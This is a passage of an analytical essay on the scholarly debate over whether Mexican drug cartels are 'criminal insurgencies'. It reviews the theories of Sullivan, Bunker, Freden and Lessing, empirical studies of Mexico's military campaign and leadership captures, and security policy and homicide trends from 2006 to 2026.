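| Market | Selling drugs, using violence to control competitors | Several cities or states, sometimes abroad | Tends to be centralized | Mostly about the market, sometimes openly political |
| Mercenary or political | Power, money and violence for hire | Global, or trying to be | Networked, like some cartels and terrorist groups | Developed political aims |

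A police officer can observe most of these markers, such as how far a gang's operations reach and whom it attacks. Political aims are much harder to observe, and the dispute is mainly over whether gangs have them. Sullivan conceded that most third-generation gangs had so far been mainly mercenary and only some had pursued political or social goals of their own.

He wrote only that gangs could progress through the generations. He did not estimate how many turf gangs ever expand beyond their few blocks, which is the number an official deciding whether to send soldiers would need most. If one gang in a hundred advances, treating all hundred as future insurgents does far more harm than waiting.

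In 1998 Sullivan and Bunker proposed a similar scheme for cartels, with three phases. The first was the "aggressive competitor", modelled on Colombia's Medellín cartel, which fought the state openly. The second was the "subtle co-opter", modelled on the Cali cartel, which relied more on bribes and had no single boss to arrest. Sullivan and Bunker therefore considered Cali more advanced, although a ranking of danger by the number of police killed would have put Medellín first. They thought the third phase, a "criminal state successor" that ruled its own enclave, had not yet fully emerged.

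### Manwaring's stronger claim

Max Manwaring, also at the Army War College, went further in *Street Gangs: The New Urban Insurgency* (2005). He accepted that gangs and insurgents have different motives and methods, but argued that the most developed gangs share the insurgents' ultimate objective of deposing or controlling the government. In his view, a gang that wants to do business freely must eventually take political power to guarantee that freedom.

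That last step is doubtful. Many businesses want a friendly government, but nearly all find it cheaper to buy a particular decision than to run a country. The phrase "depose or control" is also broad enough to cover both a coup and the bribing of a mayor. There is much better evidence for a more modest version of Manwaring's view, which Sullivan later summarized, in which gangs use complicity, intimidation and corruption to control individual bureaucrats and, through them, an enclave.

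### Sullivan's four levels

Bunker (2014), in *Not Your Grandfather’s Insurgency*, credited Sullivan with first setting out criminal insurgency in 2008, as a description of Mexico. Sullivan dealt with Metz's difficulty by dropping the requirement that insurgents seek legitimacy as rulers of the state. Criminal insurgents, he wrote, have as their "sole political motive" to gain "autonomy and economic control over territory". He described four levels:

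- Local control. A gang dominates a neighbourhood or town, taxes it and holds a near-monopoly on violence there. The police may stay away.
- A battle for the parallel state. Gangs fight one another over who will run such an area, and the violence spills over onto residents, police and soldiers.
- Combat with the state. The government cracks down and the cartel attacks it to keep its freedom of action.
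- Collapse. Unchecked violence and corruption leave the state unable to respond. Sullivan thought this had not happened in Mexico or Central America, and suggested Guinea-Bissau as a possible case.

These levels look like a ladder, but a group can reach open combat simply because the government attacked it, without having become more ambitious.

The battle for the parallel state is the least convincing level, because it counts a war between two gangs as an insurgency. Sullivan reasoned that one gang is trying to replace the other as ruler of the enclave. But most of the killing in Mexico was between traffickers, so anyone who rejects that reasoning has to discard much of the evidence for an insurgency.

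### How a zone of impunity becomes a rival government

The process starts where the state is weak or its officials are corrupt. Sullivan argued that the end of one-party rule made this worse in Mexico. The ruling party, the PRI, had set limits for traffickers. After it lost the presidency in 2000, cartels could make their own arrangements with local politicians, and in some places they began to dictate what the authorities could do.

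The gang then starts charging residents and shopkeepers for protection, so it now earns money from holding the town as well as from moving drugs through it. Other thieves become competitors for the same income, which gives the gang a reason to drive them out. It threatens reporters because they can bring unwelcome attention. It may pay for a water connection or repair a community hall, and people with a stolen truck or an unpaid debt may begin to take their complaints to the gang because it can get results.

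By then the gang is doing part of a government's work, even if none of its members ever wanted to. Sullivan and a co-author, Carlos Rosales, called such groups "accidental insurgents".

Each step is plausible, but there was little evidence of how often the whole process occurred. The Mexican government admitted in early 2009 that it had 233 "zones of impunity", which is hard to reconcile with Calderón's claim in February that he had not lost any part of the country. Another count that year gave 980. Sullivan cited both figures and wrote that the subject needed more research. The fourfold difference suggests that the people counting had not agreed on what a zone was. They might have included both districts where police avoid certain streets and municipalities where a cartel chooses the mayor, which are very different problems.

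Sullivan also cited an estimate from Blog del Narco, an anonymous website, that traffickers controlled 30 percent of Mexico's territory. He thought the figure was probably conservative, though it is hard to see how he could know. He was more careful in a comment on Bunker's 2011 essay about the cartel debate, where he suspected that they were "all at the stage of grounded hypotheses". Officials who declined to reorganize a country's security policy around a hypothesis may have had good reason.

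### The objection that cartels do not want power

Phil Williams, a specialist in organized crime at the University of Pittsburgh, and Paul Rexton Kan, of the Army War College, published a dissent in 2010. They were among those who saw cartel members as violent entrepreneurs in an overcrowded illegal market. On this view, cartels mainly attack one another, the damage to the state is largely a by-product, and the right response is law enforcement that reduces the violence to a manageable level. Kan preferred the term "high-intensity crime", which conveys the scale of the killing without implying a political aim.

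In response to Williams's point about the market, Sullivan argued that the cartels wanted control of *plazas*, or smuggling corridors, and that whoever holds one ends up ruling the people in it. Bunker replied to Kan that a group can gain political control without a political motive. Criminal insurgency may be unplanned, he wrote, but once a group has freed itself from the state, it has de facto political control of the towns under its influence.

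Bunker is right that people in such a town live under the gang's rule whatever its leaders want. But a definition based only on effects is far too broad to be of much use to a defence minister. It covers both the Zetas and what the same essay calls a "plutocratic insurgency", in which multinational companies and the very rich use tax havens, lawyers and lobbyists to escape state authority, mostly without violence.

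Diane Davis, a sociologist then at MIT, took a position between the two camps. According to Sullivan, she thought cartels take over some of the state's functions without seeking to remove the government, and are better understood as self-sustaining networks than as anti-state insurgents. She and Sullivan gave much the same account of what the cartels did.

### The objection that cartels have no ideology

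Brad Freden, an American diplomat studying at the Naval War College, made the fullest case against the insurgent label in *The COIN Approach to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2011; COIN stands for counterinsurgency). He called the situation "1920's Chicago on steroids" and argued that insurgents want political power as an end in itself, whereas cartels want political influence as a means to money. Cartels, he argued, have no beliefs that could attract followers, so they can only buy support or frighten people into giving it.

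Freden relied on the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which defined an insurgency as an organized movement aimed at overthrowing a government. He also quoted Metz, who had helped to start the idea that Freden was criticizing. In a 2004 study, Metz and Raymond Millen wrote that national insurgencies in particular depend on ideology to unify and inspire their members.

Sullivan and Bunker (2011) gave a partial reply in *Rethinking Insurgency*. They thought some cartels drew on new social and spiritual movements, including a culture that celebrates traffickers, and might be waging a spiritual insurgency alongside the criminal one. Bunker later named the cartel La Familia Michoacana and its successor, the Knights Templar, as the clearest Mexican examples.

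Freden was unimpressed, writing that Mexicans in dangerous jobs have prayed to patron saints for centuries, and that cartel gunmen no more fight for Santa Muerte, a folk saint of death, than bus drivers speed for the Virgin Mary. His argument is good for Santa Muerte but weaker for La Familia, whose leader, Nazario Moreno, wrote a book of moral sayings and made recruits study it. Even so, there is stronger evidence that Moreno's teaching disciplined his own men than that it won over anyone else.

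American joint doctrine did not adopt the broader definition of insurgency, which includes nullifying political control, until 2013. A cartel that did not meet the Army's 2006 definition could therefore meet the later one without having changed its behaviour.

### The risk of misapplied counterinsurgency

Freden thought a wrong label would lead to a wrong response, and others were already arguing about what the response should be. Culp (2011), in *Strategy for Military Counter Drug Operations*, complained that the Mexican army concentrated on seizing drugs and arresting leaders, and warned that it would fail in the long run unless it approached the work as counterinsurgency. Within six weeks Corcoran (2011), in *COIN in Mexico?*, replied that counterinsurgency theory offered a few sensible ideas but was an imperfect general guide.

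The version of counterinsurgency then in fashion, drawn from Iraq and Afghanistan, focused on protecting the population and winning its support. Freden argued that spending money to win over Mexicans would be a waste because they already supported their government against the cartels. In a 2011 Pew poll, 84 percent favoured using the army against traffickers.

The poll is weaker evidence than he thought. It measured national opinion, but people in a cartel-held town can fully support the government and still be unable to report a crime safely. Protecting them might matter a great deal even if the government already has their support.

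His argument about Colombia is better. The Colombian army used counterinsurgency against the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla movement that later moved into the drug trade. The Medellín and Cali cartels fell to a different campaign, led by the police, that targeted their leaders. Advocates who cited Colombia as a model for Mexico often treated the two campaigns as one.

A study in Small Wars Journal (2012) defended the insurgency framework against such criticism. It classed both the Colombian cartels and the gangs of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, or informal settlements, as criminal insurgencies, and judged American counterinsurgency methods highly effective against the Rio gangs. But it conceded that a campaign focused on the enemy had worked against the Medellín and Cali cartels, and that some counterinsurgency principles are much less effective against a group held together by money. If two groups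 with the same label call for different methods, a government cannot use the label to choose between those methods.

The two camps were also closer on policy than their terms suggest. Bunker wrote that police and federal law enforcement were better suited than the army to fighting criminal insurgents, although the army might be the only option where local police were corrupt. Freden, who insisted that cartels were ordinary criminal organizations, accepted that soldiers would have to stand in for broken police forces in the short term. He also wanted Mexico to consider emergency powers that would suspend some suspects' right to appeal against extradition.

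### Kalyvas and the comparison with civil war

In *How Civil Wars Help Explain Organized Crime—and How They Do Not* (2015), Stathis Kalyvas, a scholar of civil war, rejected describing large-scale crime as civil war or civil war as crime. He proposed that researchers instead compare the two on particular questions, such as how fighting starts and ends, and how groups organize, use violence and govern territory.

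Sullivan and Bunker would probably reply that the old categories are the problem. They argued that globalization may be changing the nature of states, and that criminals have become part of that change. But Kalyvas's approach also lets a researcher study that possibility, for example by comparing how a cartel and a guerrilla army tax a village, without first deciding that they are the same kind of thing. It would also have helped with the zones of impunity by making researchers specify what the gangs controlled in each place.

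### Lessing's alternative

A reader commenting on Freden's article in Small Wars Journal suggested that Calderón's offensive had turned a fairly peaceful coexistence into a limited war. The reader thought the cartels attacked officials to protect their business and had no wish to impose a new political system.

The political scientist Benjamin Lessing developed a similar idea into a theory in *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* (2015). He argued that cartels fight one another to conquer territory and smuggling routes, but fight the state only to constrain it, meaning to change what it does to them. Unlike a rebel army, which may hope to win outright and stop fighting, a cartel neither can nor wants to defeat the state, so its violence must bring it more benefit than harm while the fighting continues.

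Lessing described two ways in which a cartel can gain from attacking the state. In violent lobbying, it attacks to change national policy, as Pablo Escobar did when he used bombings and kidnappings to fight extradition from Colombia. In violent corruption, it threatens the officials who enforce the law so that they will take bribes, and accept smaller ones. A change in policy benefits every trafficker, so each cartel would rather let another carry out the attacks. Lessing therefore expected violent lobbying to be rarer where many cartels are at war with one another, as in Mexico.

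In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), Lessing explains at length why a cartel would attack a government that can always send more soldiers. He argues that the soldiers often come whether or not the cartel attacks. He calls a crackdown "conditional" when the state hits groups harder for using more violence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cartel earns 100. Fighting the state costs it 10 in men, weapons and lost trade, but saves it 15 because frightened officials make fewer raids and seizures.

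| Crackdown | Cartel stays quiet | Cartel fights the state |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 40 either way | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 10 − 40 + 15 = 65 |
| Costs 20 if quiet, 60 if violent | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 10 − 60 + 15 = 45 |

Under the unconditional crackdown, the cartel does better by fighting, which yields 65, than by staying quiet, which yields 60. The conditional crackdown makes staying quiet much better, at 80 against 45 for fighting. Without extra punishment for violence, the cartel gains only 5 by fighting, so a government can change its choice by adding a punishment slightly greater than 5.

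More force on its own can give cartels more reason to fight. Suppose that fighting averts three-eighths of a cartel's losses, which is the same 15 when the crackdown costs it 40. If the government doubles the crackdown to 80 for all cartels, a quiet one keeps 20 and a violent one keeps 40, so the reward for fighting rises from 5 to 20. If it halves the crackdown to 20 for all cartels, a quiet one keeps 80 and a violent one keeps 77.5.

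Conditional repression is harder in practice than in theory. The government has to know who carried out an attack, and a cartel can try to frame a rival. Commanders have to hold back from groups that stay quiet, which looks like corruption and will sometimes be corruption. Politicians have to defend a policy that leaves a quiet cartel with 80, more than it could earn under the uniform crackdown. Lessing's main example of success was Rio from 2008, where the police announced in advance which favelas they would occupy and put less effort into hunting gang members who did not resist. Armed clashes fell for several years, until the programme began to break down.

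### Michoacán, 2006 to 2014

La Familia Michoacana is a good test of these theories because it did several things that critics said cartels do not do. In September 2006 its gunmen threw five severed heads onto the floor of a nightclub in Uruapan and left a message calling the killings divine justice. Two months later it bought newspaper advertisements that presented it as Michoacán's protector against kidnappers and methamphetamine dealers, although it also made the drug.

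Calderón sent troops to the state that December. In May 2009 federal forces arrested about thirty local officials, including ten mayors, on suspicion of working for La Familia. The cases collapsed for lack of evidence, and within two years the courts had released nearly all the officials. In July 2009 federal police captured one of the group's senior leaders. La Familia attacked police posts in several cities, and its gunmen murdered twelve federal officers and left the bodies beside a road. Sullivan cited the July attacks as an example of combat with the state.

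A few days later Servando Gómez, another leader, telephoned a local television programme and proposed a national pact. He said La Familia respected the president and the army, and that its quarrel was with federal police who went after its members' families. The government refused to negotiate.

In December 2010 the government announced that its forces had killed Moreno, but he had survived. Within months he and Gómez were running a breakaway group, the Knights Templar. The Templars charged avocado and lime growers by weight or by area and took a share of the iron ore trade through the port of Lázaro Cárdenas. They also heard disputes over debts, land and family matters, and enforced their rulings. Two scholars at the state university in Morelia, Jerjes Aguirre and Hugo Amador Herrera, argued that La Familia had already been mainly engaged in commercial, judicial and social functions like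 these rather than in drug trafficking.

Both groups were also involved in politics. Luisa María Calderón, the president's sister, lost the 2011 election for governor and said that traffickers had threatened voters and candidates to help the PRI. In 2014 federal prosecutors arrested Jesús Reyna, who had been acting governor the year before, over alleged meetings with the Templars, which he denied. The Templars plainly cared who held office, though it is hard to know how many votes the threats changed.

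This was not an insurgency under the Army's 2006 definition, because neither group tried to overthrow the Mexican government. It was one under the 2013 definition, because for several years the Templars made the state's authority largely ineffective across much of the Tierra Caliente, the hot lowlands of southern and western Michoacán. It also fits Sullivan's definition, and his account of how a protection racket becomes a kind of government fits Michoacán better than any of his critics' accounts. Freden's claim that cartels make no effort to take over the functions of government was wrong in Michoacán.

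Freden was right, however, that fear could keep people neutral but could not win their lasting support. A few years of arbitration and charity won the Templars very few people who would fight for them without pay. In February 2013 farmers and ranchers in the Tierra Caliente took up arms against the Templars, whose demands had grown unbearable. In early 2014 the federal government sent reinforcements, who worked beside these self-defence groups. That March, soldiers and marines killed Moreno, who had earlier been wrongly reported dead. Federal police caught Gómez in February 2015.

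Lessing's theory best explains the events of July 2009. La Familia attacked after losing a leader, then offered a pact that concerned how the police treated it. Sullivan also expected cartels to retaliate when the state cracks down, so the attacks alone do not favour either theory. The offer is better evidence for Lessing, but it took little effort to make, and Gómez may have wanted publicity more than an agreement.

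Neither Calderón nor his successor tried conditional repression in Michoacán for long enough to tell whether it would have kept the peace.

### Words and predictions

Much of the argument was about what "insurgency" meant. Freden wrote that the cartels had no political aspirations "other than to be left alone". Sullivan wrote that they wanted autonomy and economic control over territory. These descriptions are nearly the same, and the two men disagreed mainly about whether to call it insurgency, which more evidence from Michoacán would not have settled.

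The two sides predict different outcomes on other points. Suppose one cartel defeats its rivals in a city and the killing stops. If Williams and Kan are right that competition drives most of the violence, the worst is over. Sullivan would expect the winner to use the calm to tax more businesses and choose more officials. Both could be partly right, because murders can fall while extortion rises. A government that tracks only homicides would then miss the outcome Sullivan feared.

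Conditional repression has the same problem. If it succeeds, a cartel stops attacking the police, which in Sullivan and Bunker's scheme might be a move from the Medellín model to the Cali one. Lessing's policy is designed to reduce violence against the state, so a government that adopted it would still need another way to recover the towns the cartel controls.

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens when a government sends more force against every cartel at once. Freden expected that removing their leaders would break the cartels, as he thought it had in Colombia. Lessing's theory implies that a heavier crackdown will give cartels more reason to fight if it hits quiet and violent groups alike. Calderón's campaign, which pursued the leaders of all the main cartels, was close to a direct test of both predictions.

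## What Mexico's military campaign produced, 2006 to 2026

Mexico averaged 28.6 murders a day at the start of Calderón's term and about 100 by the end of his successor's, in 2018. President Claudia Sheinbaum quoted those figures in November 2026, according to Entre Líneas' *Homicidios dolosos se redujeron 50 por ciento* (2026). They do not by themselves show that the military campaign increased violence, because governments send soldiers where they expect violence. Alejandro Poiré, Calderón's security spokesman, and a co-author argued in 2011 that cartels were already fighting over territory in the places where the government stepped in. Testing that argument requires towns where the government cracked down for some reason other than the town's own violence.

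### Towns with close elections

In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), the economist Melissa Dell found such towns through mayoral elections. Mexican mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and mayors from Calderón's party, the PAN, were more likely to ask for federal help and pass on information about local traffickers. Whether a PAN candidate wins or loses by a point or two is close to luck, while a town that gives the PAN a landslide probably differs from other towns in many ways.

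Dell compared 152 municipalities where the PAN won or lost by five percentage points or less in 2007 and 2008. The 70 municipalities it won and the 82 it lost had been alike in income, schooling, turnout and other respects. She fitted one line relating violence to the PAN's margin where it lost and another where it won, and took the gap between the two lines at a margin of zero as the effect of a PAN victory.

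After a PAN mayor took office, a municipality had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year than one where the party had narrowly lost. In a town of 50,000, that is about 15 extra killings a year. Over 85 percent of drug-related violence was traffickers killing one another, and the increases were concentrated in places valuable for smuggling. Dell argues that arrests weakened the group in control and rivals then tried to take its territory. The rivals risked little by killing, since fewer than one homicide in five in Mexico led to an arrest, and in Chihuahua in 2010 only 3.6 percent did.

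Traffickers also changed their routes. Dell assumed in her model that they took the cheapest route to the US border and that a close PAN victory was an obstacle. In municipalities where the model predicted a new route, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent, and the value of drugs seized rose by 18 percent.

Other researchers objected that an earlier version of Dell's study did not directly measure what the government did. The published article partly addresses this objection with evidence that high-level drug arrests, though rare, were about twice as common after close PAN victories. A more important limit is that soldiers were operating across the country, whichever party ran the town, so Dell measured the effect of having a mayor who was likely to cooperate with the campaign, not the effect of sending the army.

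### What happened when a leader fell

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) covers the 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. It compares each municipality with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of municipalities that had followed the same trend in killings but had no captures. Official counts of drug-related deaths began only in December 2006, so the study uses homicides of men aged 15 to 39, the group whose deaths tracked those counts most closely.

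In the six months after a leader was removed, these homicides were 31 to 37 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and homicides among everyone else rose by about 34 percent. After six months the researchers could no longer detect an effect in the town itself, but killings of the general population rose by about 30 percent in neighbouring towns. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the town where it happened. The wider harm from removing a leader may occur because he restrains his local cells, and without him they turn to kidnapping and extortion.

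The estimates for leaders cover only 13 municipalities and leave out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of the country's drug-related killings. The calculations have held up well, however. FORRT's *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, records that a team reanalysed the data and reproduced 13 of 15 claims. The two failures were trivial, as both involved a p-value exactly at the cut-off, and one also had a sample size with two digits swapped.

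Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, used the timing of captures in a similar way and also found that homicides rose. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, they also found that the first major military operations did not themselves increase homicides, which critics of the army often leave out. If that is right, the rise in homicides came more from removing leaders than from deploying soldiers.

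Researchers disagree about when removing a criminal group's leader affects violence. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues that the removal weakens the group and reduces violence for a while, before the group fragments. The overview site Mexico Violence adds that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting him, though nobody fully understands why.

The cartels did fragment. Dell counts six major trafficking organizations in 2007 and 16 by 2011. Medina Mora, Calderón's attorney general, had wanted to break the cartels into smaller groups, and Freden had expected the loss of leaders to break them up. But the smaller groups were still strong enough to fight one another.

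Lessing's theory is harder to judge from these studies because it concerns attacks on the state. Such attacks and clashes accounted for less than 10 percent of the deaths in the government's data, too few for Gabriela Calderón and colleagues to measure whether captures provoked this violence.

### Mayors without protection

Attacks on officials are better evidence. *High-Profile Criminal Violence* (Trejo and Ley 2019) counts them from 2007 to 2012. Cartels murdered 64 mayors and dozens of other local officials, candidates and party activists. Including attempted murders, kidnappings and public death threats, there were 311 attacks. The attacks were puzzling because a cartel usually prefers to bribe a mayor quietly.

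Trejo and Ley blame party politics. The federal government protected PAN officials in Tijuana, cooperated only partly with the PRI in Ciudad Juárez, and fought with the left-wing PRD in Apatzingán, Michoacán, leaving its officials exposed. In their account, cartels exploited this by attacking in towns that lacked federal protection. Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico* applied the argument to a coming election and warned of more such attacks, because opposition parties governed many of the states about to vote. In a later book chapter, *Why the State's War against the Cartels Intensified Violence* (2020), Trejo and Ley link the military deployment to a five-fold rise in violence and argue that partisan conflict made it much worse.

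Dell found more killing where the PAN won, but most of the killings she counted were of traffickers by other traffickers. Trejo and Ley counted attacks on politicians, so the two findings are compatible. A crackdown can start a turf war in one town while a lack of federal protection leads to the murder of a mayor in another. Other work on close elections finds that towns cooperate more on policing when the same party governs their neighbours, and that this cooperation reduces homicides.

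Trejo and Ley see the attacks as attempts to take control of local government, which supports Sullivan's view of what cartels want. But they recommend better protection for mayors of every party, which does not require a new label for the cartels.

### A model of cartel recruitment

A model by Rafael Prieto-Curiel and two colleagues drew wide attention when *Science* published it in September 2023. The preprint, *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (2023), uses one differential equation for each of 150 cartels. A cartel grows by recruiting and shrinks through arrests, deaths in fights with rivals, and "saturation", the losses that come with size. In the model, halving recruitment reduced homicides by 25 percent and worked much better than making more arrests. The researchers expected violence to keep rising if nothing changed.

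A reply, *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023), argued that the model relied on so many arbitrary assumptions that it was no more useful than an educated guess at the share of members who die or go to jail each week. It also pointed out that, in the model, halving recruitment and doubling arrests together works better than halving recruitment alone. This contradicts the claim that cutting recruitment is "the only way" to reduce violence. The forecast has also proved inaccurate, since Mexico's official murder count had halved by late 2026.

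### Soldiers bound by police rules

Because Calderón and Peña Nieto classed the cartels as organized crime, their soldiers had to follow the rules for police, but they lacked the training and legal powers of police. Mexico's constitution makes public security a civilian task and restricts the armed forces in peacetime to functions connected with military discipline. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that soldiers could help civilian authorities who asked, but no law set out how long they could stay or who would supervise them.

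In June 2014 soldiers killed 22 people at a warehouse in Tlatlaya, west of Mexico City. The National Human Rights Commission concluded that the soldiers had executed at least 12 of them. Human rights lawyers later published an army order telling troops to *abatir* criminals at night. Soldiers use the verb to mean "kill". A commander could not lawfully give such an order under police rules, and executing people who have surrendered is a crime even in armed conflict.

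The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Jessica Zarkin argue that abuse of this kind is predictable. In 2021 they distinguished police who adopt military weapons and tactics from soldiers who do police work. Soldiers train to overwhelm an enemy, whereas police are supposed to use as little force as possible. They later studied complaints to the human rights commission and found that militarized policing led to more abuse. Yet when they showed a national sample of Mexicans pictures of officers with different uniforms and weapons, respondents judged the military-looking officers more effective and more respectful of civil liberties. A politician who sends soldiers can therefore expect to gain support even if abuses increase.

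The army was unhappy too. In December 2016 the defence minister, General Salvador Cienfuegos, complained that none of his officers had studied to chase criminals, and he asked Congress for a law.

### The armed-conflict claim of 2017

If the government had recognized an armed conflict, its soldiers would have had rules written for soldiers. In May 2017 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, ranked Mexico's violence, with 23,000 deaths, as the second deadliest armed conflict of 2016, after Syria's.

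Mexico's foreign and interior ministries replied that neither the existence of criminal groups nor the use of the army against them was enough to create a non-international armed conflict. They also questioned the death toll and pointed out that several other Latin American countries had higher murder rates.

The ministries were right to dispute the institute's death toll, which was roughly the number of all murders in Mexico that year, including those unrelated to cartels. The institute soon admitted that its method was flawed. But the ministries' comparison of murder rates was no more relevant than the toll, because the legal test for an armed conflict concerns fighting between organized parties. The institute had a reasonable case that such fighting was taking place. In May 2015, for example, gunmen from the Jalisco New Generation Cartel shot down an army helicopter with a rocket-propelled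 grenade. Mexico may well have had an armed conflict with that cartel, though a far smaller one than the institute claimed.

### The Internal Security Law

In December 2017, Congress passed the Internal Security Law, which Cienfuegos had sought. The law in effect created a new category between crime and war, "internal security". It let the president declare a threat to internal security and send the armed forces to a region for up to a year, with extensions. It also treated information about these operations as a matter of national security, which would have made it hard for the public to check what the soldiers did.

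The Supreme Court struck down the whole law on 15 November 2018. The majority held that Congress had no power to pass it, and that the law tried to normalise military policing by renaming it. The court did not order the soldiers back to barracks, so they continued the same work without the law.

### "Hugs, not bullets"

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president two weeks later. His slogan was "hugs, not bullets", and he promised to fight the causes of crime with scholarships and jobs. In January 2019 he announced that the war was officially over and that catching cartel bosses was no longer the army's main task.

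López Obrador softened the government's language but made the military's role in policing more permanent. In March 2019 a constitutional amendment created the National Guard, which was legally a civilian force but drew most of its members from the army and navy. The amendment also allowed the president to use the armed forces for policing for five years, which Congress later extended to 2028. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked an attempt to put the Guard under the defence ministry, but another constitutional amendment put it there in September 2024.

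On 17 October 2019, soldiers and guardsmen surrounded a house in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, to arrest Ovidio Guzmán for extradition to the United States. He was a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the imprisoned Sinaloa Cartel leader. The troops had no search warrant, and while they waited for one, hundreds of gunmen blocked roads with burning vehicles, took soldiers hostage and attacked the housing where military families lived. About 50 prisoners escaped from the local jail. After a few hours the government ordered the troops to let Guzmán go. More than a dozen people died. President López Obrador said that capturing one criminal was not worth more than people's lives.

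It was only partly fair for critics to blame "hugs, not bullets", because the government was trying to arrest a cartel leader, which the slogan supposedly ruled out. Its own defence minister called the operation hasty and badly planned, and the delay over the warrant came from using soldiers under police rules. The release was still a clear victory for the cartel, whose violence made the state back down within an afternoon. In January 2023 the army captured Guzmán again, in an operation that killed 10 soldiers and 19 suspected gunmen. Mexico extradited him that September.

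Murders remained high under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's softer approach. The daily average fell from 100.5 in 2018 to 86.9 in September 2024, his last month in office, according to El Mañana's *Disminuyen homicidios dolosos 37%, señala CSP* (2025). But the total for his term was a record of more than 196,000, ABC Color's *Los homicidios en México caen un 37 %* (2025) reported.

### Murders and disappearances under Sheinbaum

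Sheinbaum, from the same party, kept the social programmes and the military National Guard but went back to arrests. Her security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, reported 74,033 arrests for serious crimes and 2,841 dismantled methamphetamine sites between October 2024 and October 2026. Murders fell to 43.4 a day in October 2026, half the level of September 2024, according to Infobae's *Gobierno de México reporta baja del 50% en homicidio doloso* (2026). All 32 states averaged fewer murders than in the same months of 2025.

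Sheinbaum said that nobody could refute these results. But the fall in murders had stalled since August, and the rate was still about 50 percent higher than when Calderón took office. Extortion did not initially fall with murder. Complaints in January to November 2025 were 23.1 percent higher than in the same months of 2019, as Sullivan's theory would lead one to expect when killings decline. The government says complaints fell after it began a national campaign against extortion in July 2025. Attacks on the police also continued, including a car bomb outside a local police building in Coahuayana, Michoacán, in December 2025.

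Many families of the missing do not believe the murder figures, because when killers hide a body, the victim is counted as missing rather than murdered. The national registry recorded over 50 percent more missing people in Sheinbaum's first 11 months than in López Obrador's first year, according to Proceso's *Desapariciones aumentan 56% comparado con el primer año de AMLO*. Her monthly security reports did not include disappearances.

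Hidden bodies cannot explain the fall in recorded murders unless the registry of missing people is badly wrong. Infobae's *Gobierno de México reporta más de 18 mil personas localizadas* (2026) reported that 6,215 people reported missing that year were still missing on 22 October, against 12,202 on the same date in 2025. If all of them had been murdered, adding them to the daily murder figures would give about 106 deaths a day in 2025 and about 64 in October 2026.

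Data Cívica, a Mexican research group, warned that outsiders cannot easily tell how officials have changed or reclassified records. In March 2026 the government reviewed 130,178 disappearances since 2006 and sorted them into three groups, according to Crónica's *México acumula 130,178 desaparecidos de 2006 a la fecha* (2026).

| Records | Share | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| 46,742 | 36% | Too little information to search |
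| 40,308 | 31% | Later activity, such as a tax record or a marriage |
| 43,128 | 33% | Complete information and no sign of later activity |

Some people in the middle group are probably alive. But if officials applied the same checks to new reports in 2026, the number of missing people would have dropped even if crime had not changed. According to ABC's *La ONU alerta de que las desapariciones se han vuelto «sistemáticas»*, a UN committee has called disappearances in Mexico "systematic", which the government rejects, and a civil society investigation estimated that the country has more than 72,000 unidentified bodies. On 16 August 2026, the registry still listed 133,788 people as missing.

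### The death of El Mencho

On 22 February 2026 in Tapalpa, the army tried to capture Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, the founder of the Jalisco cartel. Soldiers wounded him, and he died on the flight to Mexico City, according to Hindustan Times' *El Mencho killed*. Gunmen burned shops and banks in Guadalajara and blocked highways in several states.

The studies of Calderón's campaign gave good reason to expect worse. Lister and Correa (2026), in *Will the killing of ‘El Mencho’ set off turf wars*, reported fears of a succession war and even of a campaign like Pablo Escobar's against the Colombian state. Sinaloa was a recent warning. Its cartel had split into warring factions in September 2024, weeks after one of its leaders, Ismael Zambada, ended up in US custody. The security consultant David Saucedo predicted that smaller, more violent cartels would push up homicides, according to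 DT Next's *Mexico killed ‘El Mencho.’ What’s next for the drug cartel he led?*

By December that had not happened. García Harfuch said in June that the cartel had kept its regional leaders (Corona, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*, 2026). In July the United States named Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader and offered $5 million for him (Diario de Yucatán, *Estados Unidos revela quién quedó al frente del CJNG*, 2026). According to *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026), a US report found that the cartel had avoided an internal split. Murders nationwide kept falling until August.

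The earlier research may still hold, because it measured killings in the town where a leader fell and in neighbouring towns, where they can rise without raising the national average. But the calm suggests that the succession matters a great deal. Saucedo had said that the cleanest successions keep power in the family, though he doubted that the stepson had enough influence. The calm also has a drawback, since the country's largest cartel survived the loss of its founder with its command intact.

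### Separating the force from the label

Mexico's governments changed how they used force far more than they changed the label.

| Period | Official view of the cartels | Use of force | Murders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderón and Peña Nieto, 2006–2018 | Organized crime | Soldiers deployed, leaders targeted | 28.6 to about 100 |
| López Obrador, 2018–2024 | Organized crime, with the "war" declared over | Soldiers stayed, less pursuit of leaders | About 100 to 86.9 |
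| Sheinbaum, from October 2024 | Organized crime | Soldiers stayed, many arrests | 86.9 to 43.4 |

Mexico's label for the cartels hardly changed, so it cannot explain why murder rates more than tripled and then halved. The United States listed the Jalisco cartel as a terrorist organization in February 2025, but Mexico did not adopt the term. Mexico never treated the cartels as insurgents, so nobody can compare the results of that approach with those of treating them as criminals.

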